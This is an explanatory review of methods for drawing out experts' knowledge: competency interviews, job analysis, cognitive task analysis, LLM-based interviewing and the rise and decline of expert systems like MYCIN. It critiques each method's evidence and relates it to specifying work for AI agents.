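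Informed judges first nominate the outstanding people in a job, generally the top 5% to 10%. The comparison group, which McClelland calls typical, comes from the next 11% to 25%. Each person describes six episodes at work, three positive and three negative, including what they said, thought, felt and did. None of the interviewers, interviewees or transcript coders know who belongs to which group.

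The coders mark how often each competency appears and the highest level it reaches. For "impact and influence", taking a single action to persuade someone is a low level and assembling a political coalition is a high one. Trained coders agree 74% to 80% of the time, not corrected for chance. The researchers then keep the competencies that separate the two groups and adjust their definitions to separate the groups better.

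"Typical" is a misleading name for people in the top quarter. The comparison can show what separates excellent performers from good ones, but an employer who wants a minimum standard would also have to interview poor performers.

McClelland's review covers comparisons from more than 30 organisations and lists the 12 competencies that most often distinguished the groups. When coders counted how often each competency appeared, impact and influence distinguished the groups in 67% of 64 comparisons, and flexibility did so in 26%. Chance alone would give 10%. Selecting the 12 most successful competencies inflates these percentages somewhat, but it could hardly explain the difference between 10% and 67%. However, even the best competency failed to distinguish the groups in a third of the comparisons, and McClelland accepts that what predicts success for a banker probably won't for a mining geologist.

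The most detailed evidence comes from one multinational food and drink company, which McClelland calls Tastyfood. There he could judge executives by an outcome, their annual bonus for meeting agreed goals, instead of by nominations. Average bonuses varied with each unit's profits, so he compared each executive's bonus with others in the same unit and counted roughly the top third as outstanding.

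Ordinary regression, which gives each competency a weight and adds up the weighted scores, failed because it fitted chance patterns in small samples. A formula that correlated 0.52 with bonuses in one group of executives did not predict them in a second. A new formula fitted to the second group correlated 0.58 with bonuses there, but only 0.08 when McClelland applied it to the first.

He had more success with thresholds. In one comparison, 55% of the outstanding executives had mentioned using influence at least eight times, compared with 20% of the typical ones. Differences below eight mentions meant little. His final rule required an executive to reach the threshold on at least six of 12 competencies, including one concerned with initiative and one with working through the organisation. The table gives the share of executives who earned a top bonus.

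| Group of US executives | Met the rule | Did not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Group used to devise the rule | 100% of 12 | 29% of 17 |
| New group, same bonus year | 65% of 17 | 20% of 25 |
| Third group, 1994 bonuses | 71% of 14 | 27% of 11 |
| Newly hired executives, 1995 bonuses | 47% of 17 | 22% of 27 |

The rule, unlike the regressions, still worked on people who had not been used to devise it. The advantage was smallest among new hires, the group that matters most to an employer choosing whom to appoint, and was statistically significant at the usual level only on a one-sided test. McClelland attributes the smaller advantage to lower thresholds for newcomers from varied backgrounds.

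Turnover fell sharply too. Of 35 senior executives hired in the usual way in 1992, 17 had left by the end of 1994, but only 2 of the 32 hired using the interviews in 1993 and early 1994 had left by March 1996. The comparison was not randomized, and the new system also gave executives advice on how to succeed, so better selection may explain only part of the drop.

Successful people may simply have better stories to tell, so McClelland checked whether executives who met the rule had earned higher bonuses the year before. He reported no significant difference. But the averages were 56.1 for the 20 executives who met it and 50.6 for the eight who did not, a gap of about half a standard deviation. With only eight people in one group, the test could easily miss a real effect of that size. A second check, on 23 executives, is more reassuring because it showed almost no gap.

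Barrett and Depinet (1991), in *A reconsideration of testing for competence rather than for intelligence*, reviewed the evidence for five claims in McClelland's 1973 article and found only limited support for them. Two of the claims were that intelligence tests do not predict success at work and that competencies would predict important behaviour better. McClelland replied with studies in which college admission test scores failed to predict later success among students at an excellent college. These studies are weak evidence, because such a college admits few people with low scores, which leaves little variation to predict from.

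The Tastyfood results, published after Barrett and Depinet's review, address part of its criticism by showing that competency scores predicted bonuses in new groups. They do not show whether competency tests are better than intelligence tests, because McClelland reports no intelligence scores for the same executives. He also relied on data from McBer & Company, a consultancy that carried out such studies for clients, and acknowledges that many similar studies remain unpublished. If those were less successful, his review overstates how often competencies distinguish excellent performers from others.

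He also found that the outstanding group satisfied a general rule of this kind in 11 of 13 studies of managers, but in only one of eight studies of technical and professional staff such as geologists, consultants and insurance raters. A formula for excellent management doesn't carry over to expert work, so each expert role would need its own comparison.

These comparisons are usually small, with a median of 12 people, and mistaken nominations weaken them further. Suppose 80% of excellent clerks check the booking history first, compared with 30% of the others. If only half the nominated group is excellent, and a tenth of the comparison group is too, the rates become 55% in the nominated group and 35% in the comparison group. Among 12 clerks, that gap of 20 percentage points could result from what one or two people happened to do.

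McClelland also compared the interviews with a cheaper method, asking experts what a job requires. For one sales manager job, the interviews had identified ten competencies. Experts picked seven of these and added two that the interviews did not support. McClelland reports 74% overall agreement, which implies a list of about 19 competencies and a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48. The experts were worse at judging how much of each competency the job needed, and got the critical level right for only three of the seven.

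If the interview results are correct, this is some evidence that experts' opinions about excellence are incomplete. Either list would need more detail before anyone could use it to instruct an agent. A clerk told to practise "information seeking", one of McClelland's 12 competencies, would not know from that alone to look for a flight that the airline has moved.

### How accurate is a job analysis?

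In most job analyses, job-holders, supervisors or trained analysts report which tasks the job includes, how often each comes up and how important it is. These analyses do not compare good and poor performers. Dierdorff and Wilson (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Average reliability between raters was 0.77 for specific tasks, such as recommending a medication schedule to a patient, and 0.61 for general activities, such as supervising others.

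Job-holders looked reliable in the unadjusted estimates largely because studies use many of them. When Dierdorff and Wilson adjusted the estimates to five raters and 100 tasks, reliability was 0.76 for professional analysts, 0.49 for supervisors and other senior staff, and 0.39 for job-holders. With 25 raters, reliability for job-holders rose to 0.61. Analysts may agree more because they see the job more clearly, or because they have had the same training and fill in the same forms.

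Job-holders may also disagree without anyone being mistaken. *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) points out that people with the same job title often do different work. It also lists 16 ways in which descriptions of a job can go wrong, some cognitive, such as carelessness, information overload and halo error, and others social, such as wanting to look important or going along with a group.

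Conformity makes agreement an unreliable sign of quality, because it raises agreement while making the description less accurate. Morgeson and Campion give the example of companies that have recently adopted teamwork, where job analyses give teamwork skills more prominence than their relevance warrants. Discussion can also push a group towards extremes. In a study of assessors judging candidates, the group adopted the top mark of 5 81% of the time when three assessors had given it, but adopted a middling 3 only 61% of the time when three had given that.

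Morgeson and Campion drew most of their evidence from other areas of psychology and did not claim to know how large each error is in job analysis. They expect descriptions of concrete tasks to be less affected by these errors than judgments about the abilities a job requires, because describing tasks requires less inference. Based on their account, an easy precaution against conformity is to collect each clerk's answers separately before anyone discusses them.

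### Do good and poor performers describe the job differently?

If excellent and poor clerks described the same job differently, the differences might reveal what the excellent ones know. Morgeson and Campion list five papers on informants' level of performance, including Conley and Sackett's from 1987. Summarizing these together with studies of informants' age, sex, race, experience and education, they report that some studies found differences and others did not, and that the differences tended to be small and hard to interpret.

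In *The Relationship Between Conscientiousness, Work Attitudes, Job Performance, and Job Analysis Ratings*, Bhavsar (2011) asked 141 employees of a North Carolina non-profit to rate the activities in their jobs. Their ratings of core tasks were unrelated to how well their supervisors thought they performed. Their ratings of citizenship activities, meaning discretionary work such as helping colleagues, were somewhat related to performance, conscientiousness and work attitudes taken together.

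In an earlier study that Bhavsar set out to extend, Conte and colleagues (2005) had 365 travel agents rate 77 tasks. Agents who were more satisfied with their jobs or more committed to them tended to rate the tasks as more important and more frequent, but the correlations were small, from 0.12 to 0.23. So when two clerks describe a job differently, the reason may be that one of them likes it more.

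Bhavsar's null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Measurement error would reduce a true correlation of 0.20 between performance and task ratings to 0.13, given reliabilities of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings and 0.77 for task ratings. In a sample of 141, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant. The employees also held 92 different positions, from teacher to bus driver, so few of them were describing the same job.

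A larger study with better measures might still find no difference, possibly because of the form of the questions. Both clerks who dealt with the moved flight would say that they check passengers' entitlements every day and that doing so is very important. A survey could ask directly about opening the booking history, but only if its writer already knew that this mattered, and in this case that knowledge came from an incident.

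On this reading, ordinary job analysis describes the work but doesn't show what makes someone excellent at it. If so, an employer could get a sound list of tasks from any competent clerks without identifying the best ones. But an AI agent built from such a list might do no better than the first clerk.

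## How much can cognitive task analysis recover of what experts leave unsaid?

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, decisions and strategies behind skilled work. A survey can show that rebooking clerks check what passengers are entitled to, and a critical incident interview can show that a good clerk once did so by opening the booking history. Neither method shows why the clerk opened it on that call, when a colleague had just quoted the fare rules to the same passenger. If an interviewer asks directly, the clerk may only say "experience".

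Cognitive task analysis grew out of Flanagan's critical incident technique, according to Brown, Power and Gore's *Cognitive Task Analysis* (2024). Unlike users of Flanagan's technique, cognitive task analysts use an incident to explore what the person noticed and how they reached a decision. Brown and colleagues recommend Flanagan's technique to researchers who mainly want to know what a task involves.

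### The critical decision method

The critical decision method, one of the two most widely used versions of cognitive task analysis, grew out of research on officers who command crews at fires. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) propose that an experienced officer recognises what kind of situation it is and starts with a response that fits, improving or replacing it only if there is time. They explain that the decision theories of the time concentrated instead on how people compare options. Before starting one rescue, a firefighter pictured several times how the crew would support an unconscious car-crash victim. Someone who never compared options can't describe the comparison, so the interview concentrates on how the person read the situation.

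The interviewer takes the expert through one difficult case four times, in passes that practitioners call sweeps.

In the first sweep, the expert chooses a case and tells the story without interruption. The expert must have personally made decisions that affected the result. The airline would have to interview the second clerk, because the supervisor who told the original story doesn't know what the clerk was thinking. Klein and MacGregor look for cases from the previous three months in which someone less experienced might have failed, and also ask about errors. In a study of intensive care that Brown and colleagues describe, the interviewer asked hospital consultants to recount a difficult referral that medical specialties had disagreed about.

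In the second sweep, the interviewer tells the story back from notes and asks the expert to correct it. Together they draw a timeline and mark the turning points. An interviewer of emergency commanders found it helped to have them imagine a film of the incident and pick its key scenes. The clerk's timeline might have five entries: the passenger asks for an earlier flight, she mentions when she expects to land, the clerk opens the history, the clerk finds the moved connection, and the clerk offers two flights.

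In the third sweep, the interviewer returns to each turning point with prepared questions, called probes. The table applies six of Klein and MacGregor's probe types to the clerk's call, with invented answers.

| Type of probe | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | What did you notice before you opened the history? | She said she landed at noon. My screen said four. |
| Causal factor | What might have explained that? | The new timetable had just come in, and a lot of connections had moved. |
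| Change of goal | Did that change what you were trying to do? | I stopped pricing a new ticket and looked for a free change. |
| Earlier case | Did the call remind you of another one? | A man who missed a wedding because nobody had told him about a new time. |
| Options | What else could you have done? | Quoted the fare rules. They do say no changes. |
| Missing information | What would you have liked to know? | Whether our email about the change ever reached her. |

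The first answer is the most useful for writing instructions. A writer can use it to replace "check the booking history" with "compare any time the passenger mentions with the current booking", so that an AI agent knows when a check is urgent. Firefighters described similar cues, such as smoke colour, which indicated how hot a fire was. One commander ordered a crowd back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

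In the fourth sweep, the interviewer asks "what if?" Consultants in the intensive care study described how a novice might have handled the referral, what they would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give. For the clerk, a good question would be "What if the times had matched?" If the clerk would have opened the history anyway because of the new timetable, the mismatch was not the only trigger, and an agent that waited for a mismatch would miss some passengers.

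Interviewers adapt the probes to the job. Klein and MacGregor needed to ask about perception when they studied how paramedics recognise heart attacks, but not when they studied information systems specialists. The method takes a lot of time. A study of 31 emergency commanders produced more than 51 hours of interviews. The interviewer also has to know the field well enough to follow the answers.

Brown and colleagues hold that the researcher should understand how an expert reached a choice, not judge whether the choice was valid. This limits what the method can contribute to a standard of good work, because a clerk who confidently misreads the fare rules could give an account as detailed as the one in the table, with cues, goals and earlier cases. The employer still has to identify good clerks by some other means, and Klein and MacGregor warn that years of experience and rank are not always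 good guides. The best performers may also be too busy to take part, or may dislike talking about their work.

### Shorter interviews and thinking aloud

Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, recounts the development of applied cognitive task analysis, which she and a colleague published in 1998 for practitioners who had not studied cognitive psychology. The method has three main tools. The expert first draws a task diagram, which breaks the job into steps and shows which ones need difficult judgements. The interviewer then uses a "knowledge audit" to ask for examples of particular kinds of expertise, and a simulation interview to take the expert through a set case.

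*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides ready-made questions for the audit. One is about a time when the data or equipment pointed one way and the expert's judgement another. Another is whether part of a situation has ever just "popped" out. The analyst can put the results in a table of each difficult part of the job, why it is difficult, what mistakes people make and what cues and strategies help. For the clerk, one row might cover working out what a passenger is entitled to. This is difficult because the ticket is marked "no changes" and the exception depends on a different screen, and the common mistake is to quote the ticket.

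Some of what these interviews recover was already easy to put into words. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors she could see of the buildings towards the city centre. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., aircraft would not take off until after lunch. She could state the rule easily, but Hoffman points out that a formal operating procedure would hardly have allowed it. In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge.

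When experts think aloud, they talk while doing the task, so they don't have to rely on memory. Researchers then analyse the transcript, a procedure known as protocol analysis. Thinking aloud suits work that people do alone and quietly, such as reading an X-ray, but a clerk can't give a commentary while talking to a passenger. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found 36 studies that used the critical decision method and only four that used thinking aloud.

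### What nurses knew that textbooks left out

The best-known success of the critical decision method comes from neonatal intensive care. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed experienced nurses about times they had realised that a premature baby was developing a serious infection, often before laboratory tests confirmed it. More than a third of the signs the nurses described did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time.

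Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method to study necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20% to 40% of the infants who developed it. She interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts in patient assessment, and five with less experience. She asked each nurse for a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, then for one in which she had suspected it wrongly and one in which she had missed it. Asking about errors was sensible, because correct cases alone would make the nurses' suspicions look always reliable.

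The textbooks already listed the common signs but did not separate early from late ones. The nurses did, and they also knew which combinations mattered. Militello turned their accounts into three rules:

- One or two early abdominal signs, such as a swelling belly, make an experienced nurse suspect the disease and watch for more.
- Two or more early abdominal signs together with signs of infection, such as a change of colour or activity, usually lead the nurse to call a doctor or the charge nurse.
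- Any late abdominal sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, needs immediate attention.

These rules are specific enough for an AI agent to follow. An evaluator could also apply them to a record of the signs to check whether the agent should have called a doctor. But they describe what nurses do, and Militello did not test how well they predict the disease. Any baby is likely to show all the early signs at some point during its stay, so a rule's value depends heavily on how often it applies to babies who are well.

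Suppose that 50 of 1,000 babies develop the disease, a rate within the range Militello reports, and that the signs in the second rule appear in 80% of those babies and 10% of the others. The rule would then flag 40 babies with the disease and 95 without it, so only 30% of the alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable if the rule is used only to call a doctor to the cot. Interviews about memorable cases can suggest the 80% figure, but the 10% figure has to come from the records of ordinary babies.

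The less experienced nurses used much the same strategies as the experts, which surprised Militello. She suggests that two years on the ward may be enough to learn them. With only five nurses in the group, the comparison could easily have missed a difference. Experts may also differ mainly in how early they notice a change of colour, which a list of signs would not show.

### How much do surgeons leave out?

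Researchers can count what experts leave out when they explain a surgical procedure. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons about the recordings and used the interviews to write a checklist of 26 steps and another of decisions.

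While teaching, the surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps and 25% to 43% of the decisions. They explained how to do 26% to 50% of the steps.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) compared trauma surgeons' descriptions of how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into a damaged artery in the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five did so with instruments and visual aids available. The researchers chose a tenth surgeon at random for a structured interview. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, while the description from the structured interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others.

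This study is often cited for the claim that experts leave out 70% of what they know, but its two 70% figures measure different things. One is the share of decisions missing from a description. The other is how much more complete a description from one method was than a description from another, so going from 40% of the steps to 68% would count as a 70% improvement. The second figure also rests on a single surgeon, who may have been unusually articulate.

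*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) has a stronger design because the same surgeons appear in both conditions. Researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, and then interviewed them. They also recruited three more surgeons for structured interviews and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. The table shows what the filmed surgeons left out on average while teaching. The last row is the sum of the three rows above it.

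| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |
| All steps | 46 | 27.6 (60%) |

The figure of about 70% therefore holds for knowledge and decisions, but not for actions or the procedure as a whole. The surgeons explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

In the interviews, the surgeons described an average of 20 steps before the interviewer began to prompt them and a total of 31 afterwards. With structured questions, they therefore added 11 of the 26 steps they had left out on average, or about two-fifths. Some of the gain might have come from making a second attempt, since the prompted phase always followed the unprompted one. A control group of surgeons who tried again without prompts would show how much.

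All these percentages depend on reference lists compiled from interviews with surgeons. A step that no surgeon mentioned isn't on the list, so it can't be counted as an omission. If each surgeon had an independent two-in-three chance of mentioning each step, three surgeons would together miss one step in 27, and six would miss only about one in 700. But the chances are not independent, because surgeons who have practised the same movement for years may all have stopped noticing it. The true omission rate would then be higher than the published one.

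Other features of the lists push the figures up. If one surgeon includes a step that others consider optional, it may count as an omission for them. Sullivan and colleagues found no established list of colonoscopy steps to compare theirs with, and they accept that other experts might have produced a different one. Their checklist also includes "Obtain informed consent" and "Ensure equipment is functioning". A surgeon who can still consciously recall these steps might leave them out because they are obvious or because the trainee can see them happen.

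Their list of decisions has a more serious gap. A trainee who reads the entry "Determine how much you can push without causing harm" learns that there is a judgement to make but not how to make it. The feel of safe pressure is probably the hardest part to put into words. A surgeon could name every decision on the list and still leave out most of what makes those decisions good.

The evidence that experts leave out a great deal is still convincing. It comes from three procedures, and the steps that the cricothyrotomy surgeons added were omissions whether or not the list was complete. But the 70% figure doesn't measure tacit knowledge, because nobody has an independent count of everything a surgeon knows. A better check would compare the interviews with detailed recordings of the surgeons' hands and instruments, or test how well trainees perform after following each description.

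### Can people report how they reach a decision?

Additional detail is useful only if it is accurate. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that position could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using general theories about what would be a plausible reason.

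Experts may be more prone to this than shoppers, because they know more plausible reasons. The rebooking clerk might say that the mismatch in times prompted the check, when it was really a hesitation in the passenger's voice. An agent that followed the clerk's explanation would compare the times and ignore the hesitation.

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) showed that skill and the ability to describe it can develop separately. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce, and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. They did not know the rule behind the simulation:

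output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random error of up to 1

Here output is in thousands of tons and the workforce is in hundreds. After an output of 6,000 tons, the manager needs 700 or 800 workers to get close to the target. After 12,000 tons, the manager needs 1,000 or 1,100, although the natural reaction would be to cut the workforce.

With practice, participants controlled the factory better but became no better at answering questions about it. Instructions on how to control it improved their answers, but improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked. So a person can acquire a skill without being able to describe it, and a correct description may not help a learner who doesn't apply it. However, the participants were beginners at an unfamiliar game, while nurses and surgeons spend years discussing cases with colleagues.

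K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued, first in a 1980 article and then in their book *Protocol Analysis*, that people can reliably report whatever passes through their attention if they speak while doing the task or immediately afterwards. Saying thoughts aloud mostly slows people down. Asking them to explain or justify their thoughts is riskier, because it makes them work out an answer that was not part of the original thinking. People can't report processes that have become automatic, because these don't pass through attention.

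This account is compatible with the stockings experiment, since the shoppers were not attending to position and were answering a question about causes. It also suggests that, in a critical decision interview, the clerk's answer to "What did you notice then?" is more trustworthy than the answer to "How would a novice have handled it?", because the first is a memory of something that may have passed through attention and the second is an opinion. Even the first answer may be less reliable if the call took place three months ago. Klein and MacGregor found that people seemed to remember critical incidents well after a year or more, but vividness is not evidence of accuracy. An airline that records its calls could interview the clerk the same day and play the recording, much as Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the videos of their surgeons.

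### The chick sexers

Hatcheries employ people to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch. The sexer opens the chick's vent and looks at a tiny structure inside, which varies a great deal from bird to bird. A skilled sexer can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, but the skill takes a long time to learn, and philosophers and psychologists often cite it as one that its practitioners cannot explain.

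Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) asked a chick sexer with decades of experience to show them on photographs where to look. They compared the male and female examples and found that the structure there usually bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. They then tested people with no experience on 18 photographs that included rare and difficult types. These people got about 60% right at first and about 84% after reading short instructions that explained where to look and how males and females differ. Professional sexers averaged about 72% on the same photographs.

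Most of the visual judgement in chick sexing could be stated in one sentence, which is strong evidence against assuming that a skill can't be put into words because the people who have it say so. One page of instructions did not turn beginners into chick sexers, though. They were judging photographs, in which the bird was already held still with the right area exposed, and professionals were not used to judging from pictures.

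The researchers' method matters as much as the rule they found. The sexer pointed to the relevant place, and the researchers compared examples to work out the contrast. An expert who can't explain a judgement may still be able to show what it depends on. The rebooking clerk, for example, might go through 50 recorded calls and mark the moment in each when something seemed wrong. An analyst could then look for what those moments have in common.

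### Comparing the techniques

Hoffman published one of the first comparisons of elicitation methods in a 1987 article on expert systems, which are programs that follow explicit rules taken from human experts. He counted how many new, informative statements each method produced per minute of work, including preparation and analysis. Unstructured interviews did badly. Experts were more productive when he gave them a familiar kind of task with a constraint, such as limited time to examine an aerial photograph. Difficult cases were also useful, because they made experts reason about things they would normally do without thinking.

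In studies published in 1987 and 1990, Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues compared four techniques: structured interviews, thinking aloud, and the more artificial card sorting and laddering. In card sorting, the expert repeatedly divides cards into groups and explains each division. In laddering, the interviewer asks for broader and narrower categories until the answers form a hierarchy. Thinking aloud took the most time for what it produced, while card sorting and laddering compared well with interviews and were quicker.

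That result partly reflects the subjects they chose, which included identifying rocks and features of glaciated landscapes. Card sorting suits classification but would be little help in learning when to interrupt a passenger. Both sets of comparisons also mainly measured how much information a method produced, which matters less than whether the information would prevent mistakes.

Training studies provide a more practical measure because they test whether people perform better after learning from the results of cognitive task analysis. Brown and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon that combined 20 studies of training based on this method. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.871, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores are normally distributed, the average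 person trained this way would do better than about 81% of the comparison group.

This effect is large, but some of it may come from the extra care put into such courses. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analysing a single procedure, and a conventional course given 30 more hours of preparation would probably improve too. Brown and colleagues expect similar benefits in management, although the successes they list come mainly from medicine, aviation and the military. Militello reports that training based on critical decision interviews improved sepsis recognition and patient outcomes at a children's hospital.

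The training results are better evidence for using cognitive task analysis to instruct an agent than to evaluate one, because trainees can ask, watch and practise until an incomplete description makes sense. "Determine how much you can push" would be a weak scoring criterion for the same reason "ask a question" was for the tutor.

### Interviews by AI models

Interviewers' time is the main cost of these methods, so language models are an obvious substitute. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built an interviewer from several cooperating AI agents. One asks the questions, another takes notes and tracks which topics the interview has covered, and a third periodically simulates how the conversation might continue and recommends the most promising direction. The system tries to maximise a score for the interview as a whole:

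U = αC − βL + γE

C measures how thoroughly the answers cover the planned topics, L is the burden the questions place on the interviewee, and E measures how thoroughly the interview explores relevant topics the interviewee raised unexpectedly. A researcher sets the weights α, β and γ according to how much each matters. A researcher looking for unfamiliar expertise would give γ a high value.

In tests with simulated interviewees, SparkMe covered the planned topics 4.7% better than the best competing system and needed fewer turns. Anugraha and colleagues then tried it with 70 people in seven professions. The participants and others in their professions rated its interviews better and more adaptive than a comparison system's, and specialists in qualitative research preferred its follow-up questions.

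These interviews were about how AI is changing people's work, and most people can readily give their views on that. Recovering a surgeon's forgotten steps is a different problem. The formula rewards the system for pursuing topics that the interviewee introduces, but a clerk who has stopped noticing the mismatch in times won't introduce it. A direct test would be to have SparkMe interview surgeons about a cricothyrotomy and see whether its questions also raise the average from 20 steps to 31.

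van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach (2025), in *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, used a model in two other roles. ChatGPT took the place of the expert in some interviews about a role-playing game, and it also helped to turn transcripts into ontologies, which are formal maps of the concepts in a field and how they relate. The interviews with ChatGPT were faster and better organised than those with people. Its ontologies, however, missed much of the information that human analysts captured, and some contained material that was not in the interviews.

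The evidence is thin. Only two human experts took part, and a journal rejected the paper after reviewers objected that it compared ontologies built in different ways. The model was a version of GPT-4, and current models would probably extract more from a transcript. Using a stronger model as the expert would still be difficult, because it would learn about a job largely from what people have written. A popular game has detailed published rules, but if Militello had interviewed a model trained on the nursing textbooks of 1995, it would probably have given her their list of signs without indicating which ones come early.

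## Why did expert systems built from interviews fall out of use?

In the 1970s and 1980s, universities and companies built thousands of expert systems with rules taken from human experts. They are probably the largest trial so far of specifying expert work through interviews, and most of the early commercial systems were out of use by 1992. These programs could not ask about a step that a description left out, as a trainee surgeon could, so they lacked whatever the interviews missed. Those gaps explain only part of the decline.

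### From interview to rule

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A knowledge engineer interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules. The engineer first had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions, and then agree with the specialists on the kinds of facts the program would use, such as where a sample came from. They could then add rules fairly quickly, but testing and correcting them took a long time.

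*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in a book on MYCIN by its builders, shows how a user entered one rule in 1974. The rule identifies *Bacteroides*, a gut bacterium. The left column paraphrases what the user typed.

| User's version | Stored version |
|---|---|
| If the organism is a gram-negative rod | Stain is gram-negative; shape is rod |
| and it is anaerobic | Aerobicity is anaerobic |
| and it came from the blood | Site of the culture is blood |
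| and you think it got in through the gut | Portal of entry is the gut |
| then it is probably *Bacteroides* (certainty 9 out of 10) | Strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) for *Bacteroides* |

"Gram-negative" describes how a bacterium reacts to a laboratory dye, and anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen. Splitting "gram-negative rod" into a stain and a shape did no harm, but dropping "you think" was more serious. The original rule relied on a doctor's judgement about where the infection had started, while the stored rule treats that judgement as a fact, which must come from another rule or from the doctor at the keyboard. The interview captured what to do with the judgement but not how to make it. The colonoscopy checklist has the same gap.

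To advise on a patient, MYCIN started with a question, such as which organism was causing the infection, and searched for rules that could answer it. It then checked each rule's conditions. If a condition was unknown, it searched for other rules that might settle it, and if none did, it prompted the doctor for the information.

The 0.9 is a certainty factor, which measures how far the evidence should raise belief in the conclusion. In terms of probability, it is roughly

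CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) is the probability afterwards. If a doctor first put the chance of *Bacteroides* at 20%, this rule would raise it to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 92%.

In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, the builders admit that the specialists' numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated. The builders could in principle have separated likelihood from danger, but the specialists were unable or unwilling to give such precise figures. Each number therefore included a hidden decision about acceptable risk, which a hospital might have wanted to make for itself.

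### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist whom *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits with the term "knowledge engineering", argued that a program's performance depends more on its knowledge than on its method of reasoning. MYCIN supports his view, because it matched specialists with a simple method of working backwards from a question. But getting the knowledge was the slowest part of the work. A computer could apply thousands of rules in seconds, while people had to draw each rule out of a busy specialist, put it in the right form and check it. Feigenbaum called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

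Checking was slow because every correction could cause new mistakes. The specialist proposed a change, the engineer made it, and they reran the program on old cases to see whether its advice had become worse. If it had, they discussed what had gone wrong. Otherwise, the specialist tried new cases until one failed, and the cycle started again.

The MYCIN team tried to speed this up. Their program TEIRESIAS let specialists correct the rules directly while reviewing a case that had gone wrong, but the specialists never routinely used the whole program. The team also considered having a program read journal articles, but concluded that simplifying the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules. They found that as a field became more complex, experts seemed to have less time for such tools.

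*Knowledge Acquisition*, an account of the computer scientist Tom Gruber's doctoral research, gives the bottleneck as the main reason expert systems did not spread. Businesses chose relational databases instead, because tables of facts are much easier to build and maintain than rules. The bottleneck made expert systems expensive, but it doesn't explain why people stopped using systems that already worked.

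### Why doctors never used MYCIN

Specialists approved about 75% of MYCIN's advice in two early evaluations described in *The Problem of Evaluation*. The builders could not tell whether this was good, because nobody knew what score a human specialist would get. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) solved both problems. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer. The table omits one prescriber, a fellow in infectious diseases,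 whose score was close to those of the better faculty specialists.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
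| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings out of 80 than the best specialist, and there were only ten cases, so it is fair to conclude that it matched the specialists. That is still impressive for about 450 rules. But MYCIN worked from written summaries, so someone had already done part of the work by examining the patients and deciding which findings to record. Evaluators in the first study had complained that they could not get a feel for the patients from a typescript, and wondered how the program could.

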